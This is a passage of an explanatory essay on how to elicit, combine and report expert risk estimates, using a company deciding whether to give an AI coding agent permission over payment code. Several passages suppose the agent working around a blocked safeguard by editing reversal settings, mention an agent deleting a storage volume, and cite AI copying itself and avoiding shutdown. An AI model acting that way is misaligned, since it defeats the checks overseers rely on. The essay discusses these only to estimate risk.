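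The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other while limiting that pressure. It was developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a way to get the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, traces its main idea, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, to work he and Helmer did in 1953.

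### The steps of a Delphi

For the company, a Delphi would go like this:

1. The company fixes the question, the rule for combining the final answers and the rule for stopping.
2. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
3. A facilitator with no stake in the permission checks extreme answers for slips, removes the names, and sends everyone all six answers and reasons.
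4. Each expert answers again in private and explains any change.
5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the stopping rule applies.
6. The company combines the last set of answers, in this case with a simple average.

RAND's early version used four questionnaires. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) reports that it invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it. In the company's case, those would be the experts who said 0.5% and 30%. Only dissenters get extra work under this rule, and they can avoid it by moving towards the middle, so it is fairer to ask all six experts to defend their answers.

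*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as continuing until answers change little or not at all. The experts don't have to agree. If one settles at 1% and another at 20%, and neither has anything new to add, the Delphi is finished.

The company should set the stopping rule in advance because each extra round is another chance to get a convenient answer. A manager who wants the agent approved would stop at an average of 4% but might ask for one more round at 6%. Two rounds are probably enough, with a third only if someone raises a new fact in the second. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that answers converge mostly between the first and second rounds.

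### Adding a discussion

The IDEA protocol also starts and ends with private estimates, but in between, the experts discuss the question with a facilitator. They aim for a shared understanding rather than agreement, and the analyst combines only the second estimates.

Experts can clear up misunderstandings quickly by talking. A payment engineer can ask an AI specialist whether "the agent noticed the fault" means that the agent stopped or only logged the fault. In a written Delphi, the question and reply could take two rounds.

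The drawback is that everyone learns who holds which view. An engineer may hesitate to say 10% in front of a head of department who has just said 1%, and may still have that 1% in mind when writing the second, private answer. With six colleagues of different ranks, the company could have them discuss in writing under code names. They may still recognize each other's arguments, but nobody would have to contradict a superior aloud.

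### Comparisons with averages and meetings

Experts can agree on a wrong answer, as when six of them all say 2% and the true probability is 10%. Only questions with known answers can show whether extra rounds bring a group closer to the truth.

In 1968, RAND compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback, using 14 groups of university students who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. Dalkey found that discussion made the group's estimate less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made it more accurate.

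Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies of the method. Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

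These scores count wins and don't measure the size of the improvement. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, such as the participants' expertise and the feedback they get. They argue that a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better. This is plausible, but a count of laboratory studies can't show it.

A later paper, *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010), does report the size of the differences. Graefe and Armstrong divided 227 students into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, given the figure for 1900. In the nominal groups, people estimated alone, talked, and estimated alone again, nearly the same sequence as in the IDEA protocol. In the prediction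 markets, they traded contracts whose price served as the group's estimate.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Open meeting | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods could be due to chance. Delphi beat open meetings on two of the ten questions and was never significantly worse. Graefe and Armstrong also compared each method with the average of the group's first answers. Delphi improved on that average by a modest but statistically significant amount, while the nominal groups' improvement was not significant.

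The company might gain more from a second round than these students did. The students all drew on the same general knowledge, so they had little to tell each other, whereas the company's experts have seen different parts of the system. The student groups also had no bosses, which probably made open meetings look better than they would at the company. On the other hand, a student who half-remembers a census figure can correct the others, but nobody on the company's panel can already know the answer to a question about the next 90 days.

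Participants' feelings about the process were a poor guide to how well it worked. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement within their groups but had the most confidence in the group's answers. People in open meetings reported less disagreement and had the least confidence. Participants liked the nominal groups best.

The feedback experts see between rounds also affects their accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback, whether statistics or arguments, improved accuracy compared with no feedback. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) varied the feedback on 20 general-knowledge questions. Telling people where their answer ranked in the group was no better than showing them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to those statistics made the answers significantly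 more accurate, and people changed more of them.

On this evidence, a second round is probably worth the company's time, though it may be only slightly better than averaging the first answers. The evidence doesn't show whether a Delphi or an IDEA-style discussion would work better for the company.

### Two second rounds that look alike

Suppose the true probability of a serious incident is 10%, although nobody at the company knows this. The table shows two ways the second round might go. In one, the experts see only the group's median of 3.5%. In the other, they see everyone's reasons, and the expert who said 30% points out that the automatic reversal restores the payment code but not its settings.

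| First answer | Second answer after seeing the median | Second answer after reading about the settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 12% |
| 30% | 8% | 20% |
| Average: 8.1% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Median: 3.5% | 3.5% | 9.0% |

The sixtyfold range shrinks to fourfold in one case and fivefold in the other, but after seeing the median, the group is no closer to the truth. The median is still 6.5 points too low, and the average has gone from 1.9 points too low to 6. The company would grant a permission with an expected cost of $200,000 for a benefit of $100,000. An organizer who looked only at the spread would miss this error and call both rounds a success.

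This risk is greatest for rare harms. When most answers are low and one or two are high, the median is below the average, so any pull towards the median lowers the average. If all six experts moved the same fraction of the way to the median of 3.5%, the average would fall below the company's limit once they had moved slightly more than two-thirds of the way. If the facilitator had shown them the average of 8.1% instead, the same pull would have left the average unchanged, and the company would have refused. Because the choice of statistic can determine the decision, the company should send out the six answers with their reasons but no summary figure.

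Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the group. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which people saw only a summary of the group's answers, yet social influence was still substantial, even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review social psychology research and conclude that some pressure towards consensus remains in a Delphi. For example, other panelists may respond to an expert's confidence, which can reflect status more than knowledge.

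Both causes usually operate together. In Dalkey's experiments, how much people changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from both the group's median and the truth. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) reports 2,298 reasons that participants in three health research surveys gave for changing a score. The most common was having had time to reflect (482), followed by thinking about the question from someone else's point of view (424). Participants attributed 291 of those 424 to seeing other people's scores. Because people can reflect without seeing anyone else's answers, part of the benefit of a second round may come from simply asking the question again.

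The company can't read its experts' minds, but it can keep records that help to separate the two causes.

| Record | Suggests better reasons | Suggests a pull towards the group |
|---|---|---|
| The written reason for the change | It names a fact, or a mistake in the expert's first argument | It says "I was too high", or is blank |
| The estimates for each step on the path to an incident | One step changes, and the total follows | Only the total changes |
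| The direction of the changes | Experts move towards whoever supplied the fact, even if that person was an outlier | Everyone moves towards the middle |
| An extra estimate after reading the reasons but before seeing the numbers | Most of the change has already happened | Most of the change comes after the numbers |

The extra estimate takes each expert a few minutes and is probably the most informative of the four. Written reasons are less reliable because someone who has given in to the majority can usually find a respectable argument for doing so afterwards.

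Bolger and colleagues think research on group methods should focus on what causes "virtuous opinion change", meaning change for the better. In their experiment, group size affected how likely people were to change their opinions but not how much those opinions improved. Many revisions in the second round are therefore not evidence that the judgments got better. The company can measure improvement directly by running two rounds on its forecasts of February's rejected changes and comparing the errors.

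The facilitator should also keep the first-round answers and report them with the final ones. Dalkey found that the wider the spread in the first round, the larger the group's average error.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

The Delphi in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much disagreement can remain after several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran it from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) finished all three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and the anonymous written reasons. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated in detail only those they said they knew about, so each result is based on ratings from 34 to 163 people.

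Participants rated how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users and AI developers, are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They also rated how responsible each group is for dealing with the risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it.

Other studies define consensus differently, so a claim that experts reached consensus means little without the rule used. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy. It added together neighbouring ratings at one end of a five-point scale, such as 1 and 2, and called the consensus high above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. If 55% of a panel answers 4 and 45% answers 5, the panel has a high consensus under this rule, because everyone chose one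 of the top two ratings, but no consensus under Saeri and colleagues' rule, because only 55% chose the median.

In the vulnerability ratings, the experts reached consensus for 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median of 5, the top of the scale, but for only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and diverge on cases in the middle. The scale accounts for part of the gap, though they may still be right. A median of 5 requires at least half of the answers to be 5, so few more are needed to pass the 60% threshold, whereas the median can be 3 when only 30% of the answers are 3.

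To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no further measures specific to AI. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%.

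The experts disagreed more than these averages suggest. Most experts' expected harm was around the middle level, "substantial", but they differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, even after three rounds. The disagreement was greater for risks such as misaligned AI and the centralization of power, which have no historical frequencies to start from. The company should expect the same pattern. Its experts may soon agree about how often the agent makes small mistakes but still disagree widely about the four-hour outage, which the decision depends on.

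The published intervals show how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how much the experts disagreed or how close their average is to the truth. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, for example, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

Saeri and colleagues caution that their probabilities summarize what experts believe, not real-world frequencies. Their experts are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to volunteer. They note that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is weak support because a tenfold difference could separate 0.8% from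 8%, which could change the company's decision.

Two features of the procedure could make answers look more settled than they are. First, the later questionnaires already contained each expert's previous answers, which saves time but makes it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. Second, 58 people did not finish. If those with unusual views leave first, the spread shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind. If the expert who said 30% dropped out after the first round, that alone would bring the company's average below its limit. The company should therefore compare rounds using only the people who answered both, and keep the last answer of anyone who leaves.

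More rounds also can't fix a badly framed question. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but their scale measured harm to people and institutions. The experts interpreted the question in different ways, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

More rounds cannot settle every disagreement, even about a well-framed question. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely empirical, but disagreement about who is responsible as largely normative. They suggest methods such as adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together, for disputes that a Delphi leaves open.

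### Language models as the panel

A three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz try to make it faster by using a language model for every role. They give the same model five different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate with reasons, the model summarizes the answers without attributing them, and the personas then revise their estimates. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

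Lorenz and Fritz checked the approach against known answers by asking the panel to estimate an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, given descriptions of the agents and the other agents' results. They used three benchmarks and mainly GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The estimates were typically 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points from the true rates, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The correlation between the estimates and the true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. It fell to between −0.40 and 0.30 when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the accuracy depended on that information and not just on patterns in the numbers.

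The benchmark tests used only one round, so they show that language models can estimate such quantities well but don't show whether feedback and revision improve the estimates. The ranges around the estimates were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts with simulated panels. The simulated panels came close to the human ones on most probabilities but differed on counts and on the distant future. In the ransomware study, the human experts gave a median of 30 for the number of criminal groups that would use the most capable model, while GPT-5.1 gave 27 and Opus 4.1 gave 175.

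A more serious problem is that five personas on one model are not five independent experts. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4. The personas' errors are highly correlated, so by the earlier formula for averaging, adding more personas would hardly help.

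On one question, most of the personas made the same mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid by those who pay, but the wording was ambiguous. With each model, four of the five personas started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. The human experts had used the intended figure.

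In both panels, the fifth persona had read the question as intended and given the right answer, but the same feedback procedure led only one of them to abandon it. In the Opus 4.1 panel, it saw that the others' estimates were much lower and cut its own for the least capable AI from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." In the GPT-5.1 panel, it kept its answer and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question clearly, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

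That episode suggests that a simulated panel is best used to test the question before taking up the experts' time. The company could put its question to several models from different developers and check their reasons for signs that the question is ambiguous. It could also cheaply rerun the simulated panel whenever the agent changes. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first answers and the disagreement between models, because the final round makes a panel look more certain than it should.

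A simulated panel can't replace the people whom the agent's mistakes would hurt. A model given the persona of a merchant can guess what merchants would say, but it wouldn't bear their losses, and its answer doesn't give the company anyone's consent. Simulated answers may also be too uniform. Lorenz and Fritz cite research on simulated survey respondents in which the average answers matched those of real people but the variation was too small. Such a sample could easily miss the few merchants whom a four-hour outage would ruin. The company has its merchants' contact details, so it should ask them.

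## Keeping disagreement in the result

Experts may still disagree sharply after discussion, as the 272 specialists did about catastrophe after three rounds. The company can then average their judgments or show the decision-maker the rival views. The better choice depends on why the experts disagree, so the company should find that out first.

### Four checks

Experts may give different probabilities because they read the question differently, have seen different evidence, picture the harm arising in different ways, or want different outcomes. Checking for these causes in that order makes sense because a misreading is the easiest to fix and can look like any of the others. For example, two engineers with different outages in mind will seem to disagree about how outages happen.

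| Possible cause | What to ask each expert | What to do if the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings | What is the mildest event you would count, and which safeguards did you assume? | Clarify the question and have everyone answer again |
| Different evidence | Which records, tests or experiences did you rely on? | Share the evidence, collect what is missing, and ask again |
| Different models of harm | How would an incident most likely begin, and what result would change your mind? | Run a test on which the models disagree; until then, report a result for each model |
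| Different values | Would you give the same number if the decision were already made? What probability would you accept? | Take the preference out of the estimate and give it to whoever sets the limit |

Suppose the company runs these checks on the experts who said 0.5% and 30%, using the four steps on the path to an incident.

| | Fault | Passes tests | Survives trial | Lasts four hours | Total |
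|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who said 0.5%, at first | 40% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Same expert, after the checks | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 4% |
| Expert who said 30%, at first | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Same expert, after the checks | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

The expert who said 0.5% had overlooked that only faults that pass the tests reach the trial release, and raises the estimate for that step from 10% to 40%. The expert who said 30% had mistakenly counted any outage longer than an hour, and lowers the estimate for the last step from 80% to 40%. Their totals are now 2% and 15%. Correcting these misreadings has shrunk the gap from sixtyfold to less than eightfold, without any new information about the agent.

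The two experts had also seen different evidence about the automatic tests. One had read the vendor's report, and the other remembered a bad month. The company plants faults in 200 changes and the tests miss half of the faults, so both experts settle on 50% for that step. Their totals are now 4% and 11%.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how harm arises. The first expert is thinking of ordinary coding mistakes, which a trial release exposes well. The second thinks the agent may work around a safeguard that blocks its task, for instance by changing the settings that trigger the automatic reversal. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it deleted a storage volume. A rehearsal might settle this, though reading more documents won't. The company could block the agent's task twenty times in a copy of the system and count how often the agent tampers with the safeguard.

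The last check shows that one estimate includes a preference. The second expert admits rounding the chance of a fault up from 80% to 90% because nobody had consulted the merchants. With the original 80%, the total is about 10%. The merchants' consent still matters, but it belongs in the discussion of the limit.

Real disagreements are seldom this easy to separate. An expert who expects workarounds will see a near miss as a warning, while one who expects coding mistakes will see it as a bug that someone has since fixed. The company should still put all six experts through the checks, because it can't tell from the numbers alone which answers rest on a misreading.

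### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find the source of a much larger disagreement, over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration between eleven people who were concerned about such a catastrophe and eleven who were sceptical.

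The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explained little of even this small change, since many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their new estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

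The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates as much as possible. In the institute's example of a fairly good crux, a person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%).

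One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups also wanted different evidence, so a result that impressed one might have meant little to the other. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

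The company's rehearsal is more promising because it tests a narrow claim within days. Before running it, the company should ask both experts what estimate they would give after each possible result. If the expert who estimated 4% would keep that estimate even after the agent had tampered with a safeguard five times, the rehearsal won't bring their estimates closer.

The institute also found that little of the disagreement came from misunderstanding, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well, or from different expectations about the next few years. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

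When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The same people were more than 160-fold apart on another question, so a large gap in probabilities can depend heavily on the event and deadline the organizer chose.

The groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted. But people who disagree widely about a probability can still agree about what to do, and one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

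The project cannot show how experts in general would respond, because the organizers recruited people who disagreed strongly. They found the concerned participants through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the wider effective altruism community. Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds. The company's experts might likewise find, for example, that the agent works around safeguards when it can edit settings but not when it can edit only code.

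### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI answers

Sometimes no test would settle a disagreement, because the experts apply different standards to the same facts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health problems. After 90 minutes of training, they scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, the severity of potential harm, and how clearly the answer explained the AI's limits.

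The three raters agreed poorly. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from disagreement between raters and measurement error. Jafari and colleagues emphasize that raters disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where scores were typically 0.60 and 0.57 points from the three raters' average. In their data, however, disagreement was marginally higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations than for suicide, though both round to 0.60. Disagreement was lowest, at 0.46 points, for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale.

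In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI usually can't know.

These experts disagreed most about the AI's limits. C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

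Averaging one psychiatrist's 4 and another's 2 gives a mediocre 3, which was neither psychiatrist's view. The average also leaves out their reasons and hides that the verdict depends on which standard a developer adopts. It also hides who would bear the consequences. An AI that constantly repeats that it isn't a professional may drive away someone who has no other help, while one that never says so may encourage people to rely on it too much. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, add that majority voting can eliminate a minority view, while averaging only weakens it.

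Jafari and colleagues probably go too far in doubting that more training or discussion would have resolved the disagreement. Their reason is that one expert would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy, but they could have split the factor into two questions, whether the answer says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both, leaving only the normative question of whether recommending professional help is enough.

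The evidence for three coherent outlooks is also thin. Each outlook belongs to one person, and nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study can't distinguish a philosophy from a personal habit or inconsistency. The paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another that high scores on the harm factors mean more harm. C's very high scores on those factors could mean that C found the answers either very safe or very dangerous.

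Two of the study's recommendations would suit the company anyway. Experts should state their outlook before they start rating, so readers can see which outlook produced which rating. Strong disagreement about an item is also a reason to have a person review it. If the six experts agree about routine code changes but not about changes to the reversal settings, the company could keep requiring approval for changes to those settings.

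### Reporting rival views separately

Suppose the other four experts keep their answers of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% after the checks. The panel now has two schools of thought. Four experts are thinking of ordinary coding mistakes and say 1%, 2%, 4% and 5%, an average of 3%. Two expect the agent to work around safeguards, and both say 10%. The average of all six is 5.3%, just above the limit.

That figure depends on how many members of each school the company happened to invite. With five from the first school and one from the second, the average would have been 4.2%, and with three of each it would have been 6.5%. Writing about climate change in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) warned that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right.

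The alternative is to calculate a result for each expert or school and see whether the difference matters. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests that large differences between experts may reveal schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse their effects separately. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) likewise says that combining judgments makes sense in some cases but not in others. If the estimates from both of the company's schools were below the 5% limit, averaging them would do no harm. Because they are on opposite sides of it, the decision-maker needs to see both.

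Reporting the results separately is also more useful to the decision-maker than reporting only the 5.3% average, because it shows that the probability depends on whether the agent works around safeguards, which the company can investigate. If the first school is right, the probability is 3%, and if the second is right, it is 10%, so the combined figure exceeds 5% when the second school has more than a 29% chance of being right.

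For disagreements about values, the company could use a policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970. It uses the anonymous rounds of an ordinary Delphi to draw out the strongest opposing arguments rather than to reach agreement. Participants rate how desirable and feasible each option is, and how important and convincing each argument is. Suppose the option is to let the agent change code, but not settings, without approval. If engineers and merchants both call it feasible but only the engineers call it desirable, more evidence about feasibility won't resolve their disagreement. The company would have to change the terms, for example by compensating merchants for failed payments.

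A simpler option is a minority statement, in which anyone who disagrees with the main result writes a page that goes to the decision-maker unedited. The writer should give their probability, describe how the harm would happen, cite the evidence and explain what would change their mind. Without this page, the warning that the agent might alter the reversal settings could be reduced to a phrase such as "some experts were more cautious".

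That loss seems to be common. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official risk assessments report. Its method also recorded arguments that only one or a few people raised, such as an ethical case for restricting the chemicals before anyone had proved them toxic. The participants complained that the form had no box for "I don't know", only one for very low confidence. The company's form should have an "I don't know" box, because without it a guess from someone who has no idea looks the same as a considered minority view.

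### Ranges of probabilities

Reporting a lower and an upper probability also preserves disagreement. After the checks, the company's six answers range from 1% to 10%, which implies an expected cost between $20,000 and $200,000.

A single expert may also prefer to give a range. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* points out that, according to basic work in decision theory, a single set of probabilities need not capture what an expert knows. The European food safety regulator's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* accepts bounds on a probability as well as exact figures. An engineer who is sure the risk is below 10%, but can't say whether it is 1% or 6%, could then give 10% as an upper bound.

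Lohn proposes a more elaborate version that separates evidence for an event from evidence against it. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 17%. At most four could, so its Plausibility is 67%. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance. Based only on the sides you have seen, you might also put the probability at one in three.

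For an expert, *C* is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is the strength of the evidence that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

Lohn uses this to reinterpret the adversarial collaboration's starting estimates, 0.1% and 25%. A sceptic with *C* = 0.05% and *N* = 49.95% arrives at a probability of 0.1%. A concerned participant with the same *C* but an *N* of only 0.15% arrives at 25%. The two would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this describes the actual participants, since the concerned group also had positive reasons to expect catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

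The extra question is useful, but the combined answers can vary widely. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both treat it as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. The company should ask each expert how strong the evidence is on both sides, but should not use these rules to combine the answers.

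### How the US nuclear regulator represents disagreement

The most fully developed method of this kind comes from earthquake safety. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results, and the experts within each study also disagreed. In response, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) designed a new process in the 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version.

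The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs between the lowest and highest values that someone could defend on technical grounds. In the process's more demanding versions, a study goes roughly like this:

1. A small team of evaluators gathers the relevant data and models, with help from specialists at a first workshop.
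2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them against challenge.
3. The evaluators build a combined distribution, give each surviving model a weight and justify the weights in writing.
4. They test the draft at a third workshop, revise it and document everything.
5. An independent panel, which has followed the work throughout, decides whether to endorse it.

The SSHAC process separates the people who argue for a model from the evaluators who judge it. The evaluators have to justify on technical grounds the weight they give each model, so a model doesn't gain weight merely because many of its supporters turned up. SSHAC combines the views, but the result still shows the spread between them.

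The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tells evaluators to remove an indefensible interpretation entirely rather than keep it at a low weight to include everybody. Two of its reasons are that token weights defeat the purpose of evaluating the models and can have unforeseen effects on the result. The effect can be large for rare harms. If the company gave a baseless claim that an incident is certain a 1% weight, the combined probability would rise by almost one percentage point, about a fifth of the company's limit.

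A full SSHAC study would cost far more than the company's permission is worth, but a small version might take two days. Two engineers from outside the panel could act as evaluators while the six experts argue for their own views. Someone from another department could check that the evaluators had considered every view and given reasons for their weights.

### The case for a single number

The most practical objection is that a range may be too wide to guide a decision. The company's original answers imply an expected cost between $10,000 and $600,000, which could justify either readily granting the permission or refusing it outright. A range from the lowest answer to the highest also can't narrow as experts are added, so consulting more people can only make the result look less certain.

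Part of the reply is that the wide range reflects real disagreement, which an average would hide without reducing. The checks also narrowed the range from sixtyfold to tenfold, and sorting the experts into schools left only two figures to consider. But the limit still lies between those figures, so the company can't decide yes or no from the range alone. It also needs a rule for acting on the range. That may be one reason practitioners have been slow to adopt such methods. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that probabilistic methods still predominate and that the alternatives still have limited practical use in many fields.

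Some people worry instead that fringe views will gain credibility. If the result lists every opinion separately, an estimate of 90% based on a rumour appears beside an estimate from someone who has read the logs. Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that only relevant disagreement deserves protection, and SSHAC's requirement that a view be defensible would exclude the estimate based on a rumour.

Whoever decides which views are defensible can easily abuse that power. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups disagreed even about how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, so a panel of sceptics might have dismissed the concerned group's main reasons. The evaluators should remove a view only for a reason that others can check. For example, they can drop an estimate that assumes the agent can read a file if the access records show that it can't, but they shouldn't drop one because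 nobody else shares it. The commission warns that ranges already tend to be too narrow, partly because experts sometimes consider only published models.

The strongest objection is that a range's calibration is hard to check. If the company reports a 1% to 10% chance of an incident, a single outcome can't show that the range was wrong, whether or not an incident occurs. Over 200 similar permissions, the range would imply roughly 2 to 20 incidents, so 40 would discredit it. But few companies will ever have 200 similar permissions to count, and a panel could always avoid being wrong by answering "0% to 100%".

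The methods' supporters largely concede this. The commission states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, so it relies on the process and the independent panel. The panel can confirm that the evaluators listened to everyone, but it can't confirm that their estimate of the earthquake hazard is correct. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them. Dozens of studies with known answers have tested equal and performance weighting, so there is better evidence for using an average than a range when the goal is the most accurate forecast.

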